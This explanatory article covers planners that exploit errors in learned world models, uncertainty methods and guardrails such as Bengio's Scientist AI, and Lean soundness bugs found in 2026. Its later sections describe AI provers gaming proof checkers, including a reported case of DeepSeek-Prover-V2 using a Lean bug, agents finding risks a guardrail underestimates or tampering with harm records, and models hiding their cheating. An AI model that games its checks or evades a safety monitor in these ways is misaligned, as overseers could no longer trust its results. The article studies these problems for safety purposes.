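Policies that exploit a model's errors during training can still work on a real robot. In several comparison runs, *PlayWorld* (2026) found policies that earned high rewards in the model through actions that were poor or nonsensical in reality, yet the trained policies often worked well on the robot. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trained policies in seven world models, on two simulated tasks and with three reward designs. All of them did better than the starting policy, which had learned from examples, but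 worse than policies trained in the original simulator. On a real robot that had to lift a bottle, policies trained in two of the models completed an average of 25% and 30% of the task's stages, compared with 10% for the starting policy.

Dreamer 4 also trains its policy entirely in its own model, with two protections against exploiting the model's errors. Training penalises the policy for moving away from a copy that imitates human players. The model also learns from ordinary recordings, because learning only from successful ones would make it too optimistic. Training in the model clearly improved the policy. In the real game, Hafner and colleagues' agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long episodes, compared with 11% for a strong agent that only imitated humans. It found a diamond in 0.7% of episodes, which is far from human level, since experienced players need about 20 minutes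 to find one.

### Checking a planner's choices

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) measured how well a planner chooses between plans by carrying out the plans it had considered, including those it had rejected. A planner's success rate does not show this. Zhang and Li tested two released models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, on simulated tasks with 144 episodes each. The planner samples action sequences, keeps those whose predicted outcome is closest to an image of the goal, and samples new ones near them. A small search examined 320 sequences and a large one 9,000.

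The table gives JEPA-WM's success rates in percent. PointMaze and Wall are navigation tasks, and in Push-T the agent pushes a block to a target. The middle three columns describe the last round of candidates, and the final two show the results when the agent followed one plan to the end or replanned after every action.

| Task | Search | At least one candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate | Random candidate | One plan | Replanning |
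|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Small | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 | 61.8 | 89.6 |
| PointMaze | Large | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 91.0 |
| Push-T | Small | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 36.1 |
| Push-T | Large | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Wall | Small | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 | 27.1 | 54.9 |
| Wall | Large | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 87.5 |

The large search found much better plans, so the real differences between plans outweighed the model's errors for most of the search. But by the last round, the candidates were so similar that the top-scored one was no better than a random one. In PointMaze, the large search had a successful plan among its final candidates in about 92% of episodes, but the plan it ranked first succeeded in only 76%.

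Zhang and Li then scored the plans by the images they actually led to instead of the images the model predicted. On their scale, 0 means always choosing the best candidate and 1 is as bad as choosing at random. With the small search, JEPA-WM's result in PointMaze improved from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of its bad choices there came from wrong predictions. In Push-T it improved only from 0.58 to 0.53. Exact transitions would hardly have helped there, because the planner's measure of distance to the goal was unreliable.

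*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) found that a search with more samples can still exploit a single model's remaining errors. In Push-T, a consensus-based method succeeded 2.7 percentage points more often than a single model using three times the usual number of samples, although the uncertainty range for this difference was 0.1 to 5.3 points.

### Planning again after each step

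A robot can carry out one action, observe the result and plan again from there, a method called *model predictive control*. Each new plan starts from a real observation, so errors accumulate over one plan rather than the whole task. In Zhang and Li's experiment, replanning raised JEPA-WM's success rate in PointMaze from 62% to 90% with the small search. In Push-T, the benefit of replanning almost disappeared with the large search.

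*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot planner that uses this method. Its model learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, and the planner then controlled arms in two laboratories that did not appear in that data. It looked only one action ahead, moved the arm by at most about 13 cm, and planned again. The arm reached a target position in all trials. It picked up a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it moved the cup to a new place in 80% and the box in 65%. For the tasks of moving an object to a new place, people supplied images of the intermediate stages, so the planner never had to look far ahead. *V-JEPA 2* names accumulating error as one reason longer plans remain difficult.

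Frequent replanning is not always enough, or even helpful. Alrasheed and colleagues found that when the goal was far away, frequent replanning raised success from 23% to 30%. Extending the model's predictions as far as the goal raised success to 47%, and using nearby intermediate goals from an expert raised it to 76%. *LePlanner* (2026) reports a case in Push-T where following a whole plan succeeded in 88% of 50 episodes, but replanning after each part succeeded in only 52%. A test with the true states showed a similar gap, 90% against 43%, so model errors were not the cause. The researchers traced the gap to the objective, which scored each plan by its state at a fixed end point. *AdaReP* (2026) found that none of the replanning intervals it compared was best for all tasks and models.

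Replanning is also less effective against the selection of model errors than against their accumulation, because each new search can choose the same overrated plan. A robot whose model predicts that a box will jump into its hand could move into the lifting pose, see that the box has not moved, and make the same plan again. The robot also gets a new observation only after it has acted. If its model has the edge of a table in the wrong place, the next camera image may show a glass already falling.

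## How a planner can represent doubt about its own model

Suppose a planner has two models of its environment and gives model 1 a probability of 0.9 and model 2 a probability of 0.1. Action A has a reward of 10 if model 1 is right and −100 if model 2 is right. Action B has a reward of 2 either way. A planner that uses only the more likely model chooses A. A planner that averages over both models chooses B, because the expected reward of A is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. If the planner can first find out which model is right, at the expense of 1 unit of reward, it can choose A under model 1 and B under model 2. Its expected reward is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 − 1 = 8.2.

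The table adds a planner that assumes the worst and a second case in which model 2 has a probability of 0.01. The table's entries are expected payoffs.

| Planner | Model 2 at 10% | Model 2 at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the likeliest model | A, −1 | A, 8.9 |
| Averages over the models | B, 2 | A, 8.9 |
| Assumes the worst model | B, 2 | B, 2 |
| Pays 1 to find out first | 8.2 | 8.92 |

Averaging protects the planner from A in the first case but leaves it with a 1% chance of losing 100 in the second. The worst-case planner avoids that risk but gives up most of the possible gain.

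A prover has no reason to run an experiment like the one in the last row, because the rules Lean applies are not in doubt. It can run a tactic to see where it leads, but this only shows what follows from those rules.

### Ensembles of models

A planner needs more than one model to use any of these methods except the first. The most common approach is to train several networks on the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced a well-known version called PETS.

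PETS separates two kinds of uncertainty. Each network predicts an average and a variance for the next state, and the variance represents randomness in the environment. Disagreement between the networks represents empirical uncertainty about the rules, called *epistemic* uncertainty in this literature. To make the networks differ, PETS gives each its own training set, drawn at random from the recorded transitions with repeats allowed. Each set is as large as the original but contains only about 63% of the distinct transitions. The networks therefore tend to disagree more where data is scarce. Chua and colleagues found that five networks were enough.

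To score a sequence of actions, PETS places many simulated copies of the system, called *particles*, in the current state. It assigns each particle to a network and moves it forward by sampling from that network's predictions. In one variant, a particle keeps its network for the whole sequence, because the environment's rules do not change halfway through a plan. The score is the average reward over all particles. PETS then refines the best sequences and replans after each action. In a simulated running task, it matched two leading methods that learn without a model, using an eighth of the data of one and 1/125 of the data of the other.

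PETS scores a plan by averaging over its models, so disagreement between them does not by itself lower the score. If four networks give a plan a score of 0 and the fifth wrongly gives it 50, the average is 10, and PETS chooses that plan over a reliable one with a score of 5.

More seriously, all the networks can agree and be wrong. Suppose a robot has pushed a tall box with forces between 1 and 5 newtons, and each newton moved the box 2 cm. At 20 newtons the box would tip over. Five networks trained on these pushes may all continue the pattern and predict that a 20-newton push slides the box 40 cm. They share data, design and training method, so they are likely to extrapolate in similar ways. Resampling the data cannot help, because none of it shows the box tipping over.

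Chua and colleagues warn that the variance each network predicts takes arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training data, which can disrupt planning. This variance is therefore no safeguard here either, and a search can exploit any error that the ensemble does not reveal.

Standard MuZero has no explicit measure of uncertainty. It has only one dynamics network, so it cannot estimate uncertainty by checking whether several networks disagree. In Atari games, its networks produce probabilities over a range of possible values, but the search uses only the average of each distribution. The exploration bonus in its PUCT rule depends on how often the current search has visited an action, not on how much training data resembles the predicted state. After 40 simulated visits, the bonus is small even if no similar state came up in a real game during training. The policy prior tends to keep the search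 among familiar actions, but it does not show when the model has become unreliable.

### Penalties for unfamiliar states

A planner can use disagreement as a reason to avoid a plan. This matters most in *offline* reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot correct its model by trying things out. MOPO, the method that Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed, trains a policy inside a learned model but reduces the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

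$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

The penalty is $\lambda u(s,a)$, where $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error for action $a$ in state $s$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's total reward in the environment is at least as high as its total penalised reward in the model. This is because the value lost through a wrong prediction is at most the prediction error times the largest possible value, and the penalty subtracts at least that much at every step.

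The proof requires $u$ to be at least as large as the model's real error for every state and action. Nobody has such an estimate for a neural network, so Yu and colleagues used a heuristic based on the networks' predicted variances. If the heuristic underestimates an error, the guarantee no longer holds. The penalty in the proof is also severe. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, $\lambda$ is 0.99 × 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 99. A total error of 0.01, as in the door example for the simulation lemma, would reduce a step's reward by 0.99, when the maximum is 1.

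*MOReL* (2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and in its model any unknown pair leads to a permanent HALT state with a negative reward. Suppose a robot must take two unfamiliar steps to reach a reward of 10, and MOPO's penalty is 3 per step. Ignoring the discount, the route is still worth 4 under MOPO, but in MOReL's model the first step leads to HALT and the robot never reaches the reward. Yu and colleagues think their softer penalty may be an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risks and then return to familiar states.

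Either method can make a policy too cautious. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the recordings contain it. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) nevertheless adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes disagreement within an ensemble as the typical way to estimate the penalty. The box that tips over therefore remains a problem, because the penalty is close to zero if all five networks predict that it slides.

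### Worst cases, averages and experiments

*Robust planning* chooses the policy with the best result under the least favourable model in a set. If a door opens with a probability somewhere between 0.8 and 1, a robust planner that needs the door open plans as if the probability were 0.8. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) discuss several such planners, which assume that every transition probability is known to within some tolerance. They object that an agent could only learn all these probabilities by visiting the failures it is supposed to avoid. The set of models also has to be reasonably small. They cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

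*Bayesian planning* gives every model a probability, averages each action's value over the models, and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. Suppose the planner in the opening example sees something that has a probability of 0.2 under model 1 and 0.8 under model 2. Multiplying by the earlier probabilities gives 0.18 and 0.08. Model 1's share of the total is 69%, so its probability falls from 90% to 69%, and action A's average value falls from −1 to about −24.

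A full Bayesian planner also considers what it may learn later, so it can be worth running a test before acting, even an imperfect one. If the test reduces the reward by 1 and identifies the right model 90% of the time, the planner takes A when the result is model 1 and B otherwise. Its expected reward is then 0.81 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 + 0.18 × 2 − 1 = 6.46, still far better than the 2 it would get by taking B without testing, but with a 1% chance of losing 100. The computation needed to plan this way grows quickly, because every possible observation leads to a different set of probabilities from which the planner has to plan again.

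Using an ensemble to choose experiments takes less computation. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PEARL, which begins by seeking out the states where its ensemble's predictions vary most. MOPO would penalise those states. The better choice depends on whether the experiment is safe. A robot can push a box to learn whether it tips over, but the box could fall and damage something behind it.

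All these methods compare only the models in the planner's set. Suppose neither model 1 nor model 2 is right, but 20 observations in a row are each twice as likely under model 1. The odds in favour of model 1 rise from 9:1 to about 9.4 million:1. The planner then gives almost all the probability to a false model, and the worst case over both models may be far better than what actually happens. More evidence does not fix this if the set lacks the true model.

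### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's own proposal avoids this problem by considering an enormous set of models, which can include every world model that a computer program could simulate. Their agent gives each model some probability. They assume that the true environment is in the set, and they regard this assumption as harmless for a set this large. They also give the agent a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action on request.

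At each step, the agent ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps them in that order until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\beta$. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case reward over the models it kept. In the opening example, a $\beta$ of 0.95 keeps both models and leads to B. If model 2 has a probability of only 0.01, the same $\beta$ keeps only model 1 and leads to A.

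To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent picks one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Their main safety result is that, for any event in a broad class that has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. This holds even if nobody has described the event to the agent.

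The proof uses an imaginary copy of the true world. The copy behaves identically until the event occurs, after which every reward is zero forever. No observation can count against the copy while the event has not happened, so its probability stays in a fixed ratio to that of the true world. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always keeps this copy. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either prefers another action or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever breaks the precedent is at most

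$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

where $w$ is the initial probability of the true world and $c$ is the copy's probability as a fraction of $w$. If $w$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that letting the mentor act for a long time at first could raise $w$ considerably. That would not change $c$, which can be very small for an event that is complicated to describe.

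An agent this cautious can still do better than its mentor. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But the guarantee also depends on a mentor who would not cause the catastrophe, and the agent cannot be built as described, because no computer could calculate the probabilities of so many models. Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal that practical methods might approximate.

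### A bound on the probability of harm

A separate *guardrail* can check an agent's proposed actions, as an alternative to building caution into the agent itself. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the guardrail's models to a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. The highest estimate of harm from any member is an upper bound on the true risk, but if the guardrail relied on it, a single implausible theory could block every action. The paper's method therefore considers only theories that the evidence makes reasonably plausible.

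The guardrail sorts the theories by probability and keeps each one that holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. This invented example has four theories about one action:

| Theory | Probability | Share | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.60 = 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.98 = 0.08 | 90% |
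| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 / 1.00 = 0.02 | 0% |

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the guardrail keeps theories 1 and 2 and estimates the risk at 5%. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, it also keeps theory 3, and the estimate rises to 90%. The average over all four theories is 9.3%.

The theorem holds even when later observations depend on earlier actions. If the true theory has prior probability $p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its posterior probability never falls below $\delta p$. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta p$, then with that same probability the true theory always stays in the set, so the highest risk estimate in the set is at least as high as the true risk.

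Bengio and colleagues tested this in a small game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, so $\alpha$ must be below about 0.00005 to keep the true list in the set with 95% probability.

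Over 10,000 episodes, a very low $\alpha$ prevented nearly all explosions, but the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. With a high $\alpha$, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. It also usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Intermediate settings did about as well as averaging over the theories. Even when each action's risk is limited, the risk accumulates over an episode. A guardrail that used the true theory still allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action, since 25 actions in a row at that risk would cause an explosion about 93% of the time.

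This game shows the drawback of assuming that the true theory is in the set. Adding theories makes the assumption more plausible, but leaves less initial probability for each. The guardrail then needs a lower $\alpha$, so it keeps more theories and becomes more likely to block harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, along with the amount of computation needed to calculate the probabilities. They suggest using partial theories, similar to the stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly. Another open problem is that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, which would be model exploitation directed at the safety check.

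The method can help when an agent could tamper with the records of harm. While the records are accurate, a theory that defines harm as real damage makes the same predictions as one that defines it as recorded damage. The guardrail keeps both theories, so it can block the agent's first attempt at tampering if the theory of real damage counts tampering as harmful.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents with goals of their own. It is now the main project of LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. A world model would generate theories that explain the available evidence, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions. The system could help with research and serve as a guardrail for other AI systems.

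*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for a predictor that estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of evidence and a broad range of causal models. Before training, another program rewrites the source texts to separate established facts from claims. For example, "the Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain author wrote it, and the predictor has to explain why the author did so. This is meant to keep the predictor from imitating human goals or repeating human errors.

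Training rewards the predictor only for explaining the evidence, not for what happens after people use its answers. A guardrail estimates how much each answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

The safety argument concerns the chance that training still produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would raise the odds of harm beyond a set limit despite the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they score in training and prove that

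$$\text{probability of a dangerous predictor} \le C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, but it is difficult to know whether $R$ and $C$ are small, and neither can be calculated directly.

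Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm would require it to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. This caveat matters because errors often have a common cause. One false assumption about what harms vulnerable people could make a predictor misjudge thousands of turns in the same way, much as five networks can all miss the tipping box.

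One objection is that a system trained to predict accurately might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that the evidence is fixed during training, so influencing events would not improve the predictor's accuracy. It may predict the effects of its own answers, but training does not select it for causing them. Another objection is that the predictor's answers might not match its internal representations. Bengio and colleagues respond by making it state its intermediate assumptions in ordinary language and assign each a probability, so that people can inspect them. They acknowledge that this is only a partial solution, because a network may contain information that it cannot express in words.

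The guarantee again assumes that at least one causal model in the range is correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by allowing programs of any length. The guarantee compares the predictor with an ideal reasoner who has the same data, so both can miss a danger that the data does not reveal. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, misuse by people, or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

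LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as a mathematical case that the chance of danger is extremely small under stated conditions. Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio told the magazine Fortune he was now very convinced that AI without hidden goals is possible, although most leading laboratories were still building autonomous agents. The 2026 safety argument specifies what the program that rewrites the source texts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing $R$ by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

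## Bugs in proof checkers and errors in formal statements

The rules of Lean's logic are exact, so a prover does not need the ensembles and penalties that keep a planner from exploiting errors in its learned model. But a program applies those rules, and a bug in that program acts as an extra rule. The search can use the bug as a legal move, and training rewards the move because Lean accepted the result. Errors can also enter before the search begins, when someone writes the problem in Lean. If the formal statement differs from the intended one, even a correct proof of it does not answer the original question.

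### What an accepted proof depends on

Several layers have to be right before an accepted proof settles a mathematical question.

| Layer | What it does | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | Expresses the question in Lean | The proof answers a different question |
| Definitions | Give the words in the statement their meaning | The same, although the statement looks right |
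| Tactics and other programs that build the proof | Produce the proof term | The kernel rejects the term, unless the program interferes with the kernel |
| Kernel | Checks every step of the proof term | Lean may accept a proof of a false statement |
| Compiler, supporting software and machine | Run the kernel | The same |

A kernel is *sound* if it accepts only what follows from the axioms. According to the Lean reference manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness. That assurance covers honest mistakes, but users can also write their own tactics and notation, and these *metaprograms* can run any code while Lean processes a file. A metaprogram could change what the word "theorem" does in the rest of the file, or interfere with the kernel, which normally runs in the same process. A mathematician has no reason to do this, but an AI prover might learn to if its training rewards every accepted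 proof.

For proofs from an untrusted source, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. It runs the untrusted file in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data, and checks that the proof matches a statement in a separate, trusted file. The exported data contains no executable code, so a metaprogram in the original file cannot interfere with the kernel that does the final check. However, comparator does not protect against a bug in that kernel's own logic.

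A bug that lets a proof checker accept a contradiction is serious because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. In Lean, the statement `False` should have no proof, and every other statement follows from it in one step. Anyone who can use a bug to prove `False` can therefore prove both Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation.

### Lean's soundness bugs in 2026

Lean's designers kept the kernel small partly because people had periodically found soundness bugs in Coq, an older proof assistant now named Rocq. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its release history. But Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. In the summer of 2026, researchers using language models found several in Lean within a few weeks.

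The first fix came on July 22, in version 4.32.1. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious metaprogram could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such metaprograms could already cheat in cruder ways, and the bug did not affect comparator.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even, and triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted the conjecture. Kumar had produced his Lean file with AI assistance, and it contained no unfinished steps. He did not expect anyone to believe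 the result. His company uses a rival checker whose own correctness has been proved, and the false disproof helped advertise that checker.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes an account of the bug by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original developer. The kernel did not check some of the arguments in definitions of nested data types, such as a tree defined by a list of smaller trees. Lean's ordinary front end does check them, so only a metaprogram that passed a definition straight to the kernel could exploit the bug. De Moura describes this as an error in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory.

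On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day. They warned in the release notes that the bug worked even against comparator. The faulty definition survived the export and then reached a kernel that lacked the same check, so the sandbox did not stop it.

The developers then examined the kernel more widely. The notes for version 4.33.0, released on August 10, list twelve kernel changes, five of which the developers class as fixes for soundness bugs. Two of these fixed the July bugs, and one of the other three fixed a bug that affected people who used comparator without an additional checker. Most of the other seven changes added checks. Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) records that later in August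 the security company VulnCheck added a Lean kernel bug to the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities.

In September, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that a false proof need not involve the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a proof a few lines long that Lean marked as correct. (Anthropic had announced a genuine formal proof of the theorem, which takes 13 million lines.) The short proof relied on a function for cutting up text. Lean has a logical definition of this function for proofs and a compiled version for speed, and the two gave different results for an extreme input. A proof that used both versions could show that the same piece of text was empty and not empty.

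Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find the mismatch while testing a code review method. Lean's developers fixed a related memory problem within about three hours and the mismatch within five days. Even without knowing about the bug, a careful reader could have spotted the false proof by having Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on. The list included an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler.

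Lean 4.34.0, released on September 14, fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after testing Lean with the company's internal models. According to the release notes, each bug needs deliberately constructed input and does not arise from ordinary source code. In one, the kernel's cache of earlier comparisons made its results depend on the order of the queries. In another, the kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not determine what kind of expression it had.

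The third bug was in the software that manages memory for the kernel, not in the kernel's logic. A counter could overflow and corrupt the data, which an attacker could use to construct a false proof on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. Version 4.34.0 also requires a newer version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

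The people who found these bugs were mostly looking for them. A prover may also come across one while trying to get its proofs accepted. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs, reportedly used a bug in Lean during its evaluation.

### Checking a proof with a second kernel

One safeguard is to check the same proof with a kernel that someone else wrote. Chris Bailey wrote one, nanoda, in the programming language Rust. Mario Carneiro and others are developing lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean that they aim to prove correct. The table shows how these kernels handled four of the bugs.

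| Bug in the official kernel or its supporting software | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in nested types (July) | Did not have this bug, but an older version accepted Kumar's file | Had the same bug |
| Answers that depended on the order of questions (September) | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
| Skipped safeguard (September) | Accepted the false proof | Probably did not have the bug |
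| Overflowing counter (September) | Unaffected | Not reported |

Nanoda accepted Kumar's file because it had a separate bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and the fix came out a week before the report about the official kernel, so Kumar's proof passed only an outdated version of nanoda. The two failures were linked, because the file placed an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted exactly where the official kernel did not check. Kumar thinks the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

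Different kernels can share mistakes, just as the networks in an ensemble can. The part of lean4lean that handles these data types is a translation of the official code, so it was missing the same check. Nanoda is a separate program, but it still had the skipped safeguard. Even so, De Moura concludes that a second kernel is useful as long as people keep both kernels up to date, because Kumar's file needed two distinct bugs.

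Lean's developers also run a public set of kernel tests, made up of proofs that a kernel should accept and proofs that it should reject. Lean's *Checker "official"* lists version 4.35.0 of the official kernel as passing all 247 tests that have a right answer. Some of these tests appear to target the kinds of bug found in 2026. Passing them is good evidence that the known bugs are gone, but much weaker evidence against unknown ones.

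For another 30 tests, the page specifies no right answer. The kernel accepted some of these, rejected others and ran out of time on two. Lean's rules are exact in the sense that they leave nothing to estimate, but Lean has no complete mathematical specification that would settle every such case, so in the unsettled cases the logic is whatever the kernel accepts.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

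Extra kernels cannot catch an error in the formal statement, because they all check the same statement. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) uses the term *semantic hallucination* for a formalisation that Lean accepts but that does not mean what its author intended. The paper lists five common patterns. The last example in the table comes from the paper, and the others are invented.

| Pattern | Example |
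|---|---|
| A definition does not match the usual one | A prime is "a number whose only divisors are 1 and itself", which makes 1 a prime |
| An assumption is missing or added | Fermat's Last Theorem without the condition that the numbers are positive, which fails because 0³ + 1³ = 1³ |
| The goal changes | The statement says there are infinitely many primes, but the question was about pairs of primes that differ by 2 |
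| A quantifier is wrong | "Some prime is larger than every number" in place of "for every number, some prime is larger" |
| A number has the wrong type | 3/2 = 1.5 turns into 3/2 = 1, because division of whole numbers in Lean rounds down |

Some of these errors make a true statement false. The search may then find a disproof, which can alert people to the mistake. An error that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the prover succeeds and nobody has an obvious reason to recheck the statement.

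Trying many translations of a problem makes it more likely that the prover will prove a wrong one. Suppose a language model translates an open problem into Lean ten times. Nine translations are faithful but too hard for the prover. The tenth omits a condition that makes the problem difficult, and the prover succeeds. Although 90% of the translations were right, the only one with a proof is wrong. The same kind of selection leads a planner to the plan its model overrates, but here the transition model is exact and the error is in the goal.

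Automatic translation is still far from reliable. Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaProof's Gemini-based translator correctly translated 60% of representative IMO problems at the first attempt. It did best in algebra (81.3%) and number theory (76.9%), so it must have scored well below 60% on the other problems. Their internal translation tests used 50 problems from the IMO and 50 from the Putnam competition.

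A 60% success rate was good enough for training, where even mistranslated problems were useful. Answering questions without human review would require a higher rate, which helps explain why people translated the 2024 IMO problems by hand.

Similar errors have occurred in research mathematics. Yanahama and Sannai cite a 2025 report by Alexeev, who found many incorrect formalisations while working on Erdős problems in Lean. Some mixed up variables or boundary cases, some left out assumptions that mathematicians take for granted, and some restated the question as a different problem. For example, a prover given Erdős problem 728 without the conditions that exclude trivial cases could return a valid proof of little value.

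A language model may also rewrite a problem into one that is easier to prove without showing that the two are equivalent, as Jones warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*. In Lean, comparing the proved statement with a trusted copy of the original catches this, but someone still has to write that copy.

People therefore have to read the statement and every definition that affects its meaning, which could be hundreds of items in a large project. Yanahama and Sannai's tool reduces the number by separating the items that determine a theorem's meaning from those used only in its proof. A lemma used only in the proof cannot change the theorem's meaning, so a reviewer can leave it to the kernel and read only the statement, the definitions in it, and the definitions those depend on.

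For one theorem about Brownian motion, the mathematical model of a randomly drifting particle, the tool cut the list from 227 items to 14. The average reduction was between 94% and 99% in three projects that consisted mostly of proofs, but 27% in a cryptography project that consisted mostly of definitions. These figures measure the number of items rather than the time needed to understand them, and one difficult definition can take longer than a hundred easy ones. The method also assumes that the definitions in Lean's standard library and Mathlib are correct.

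### A wager on how long a false proof could survive

In September 2026, two specialists in formal verification publicly bet $256 on whether a flawed proof could fool experts. One, who has worked on cybersecurity and formal methods, wins if someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof within a year with a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to discover. The other writes and reviews Lean metaprograms. The proof must pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must have examined and discussed it. The flaw can be either a software bug or a subtly wrong statement.

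The security specialist argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, because Lean can score the results automatically. Reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. He thinks a model may already have cheated in Lean, since it is unclear whether OpenAI was looking for all the Lean bugs it found or noticed some when a model cheated in training. He also expects models to get better at hiding their cheating and doubts that reviewers can catch every case.

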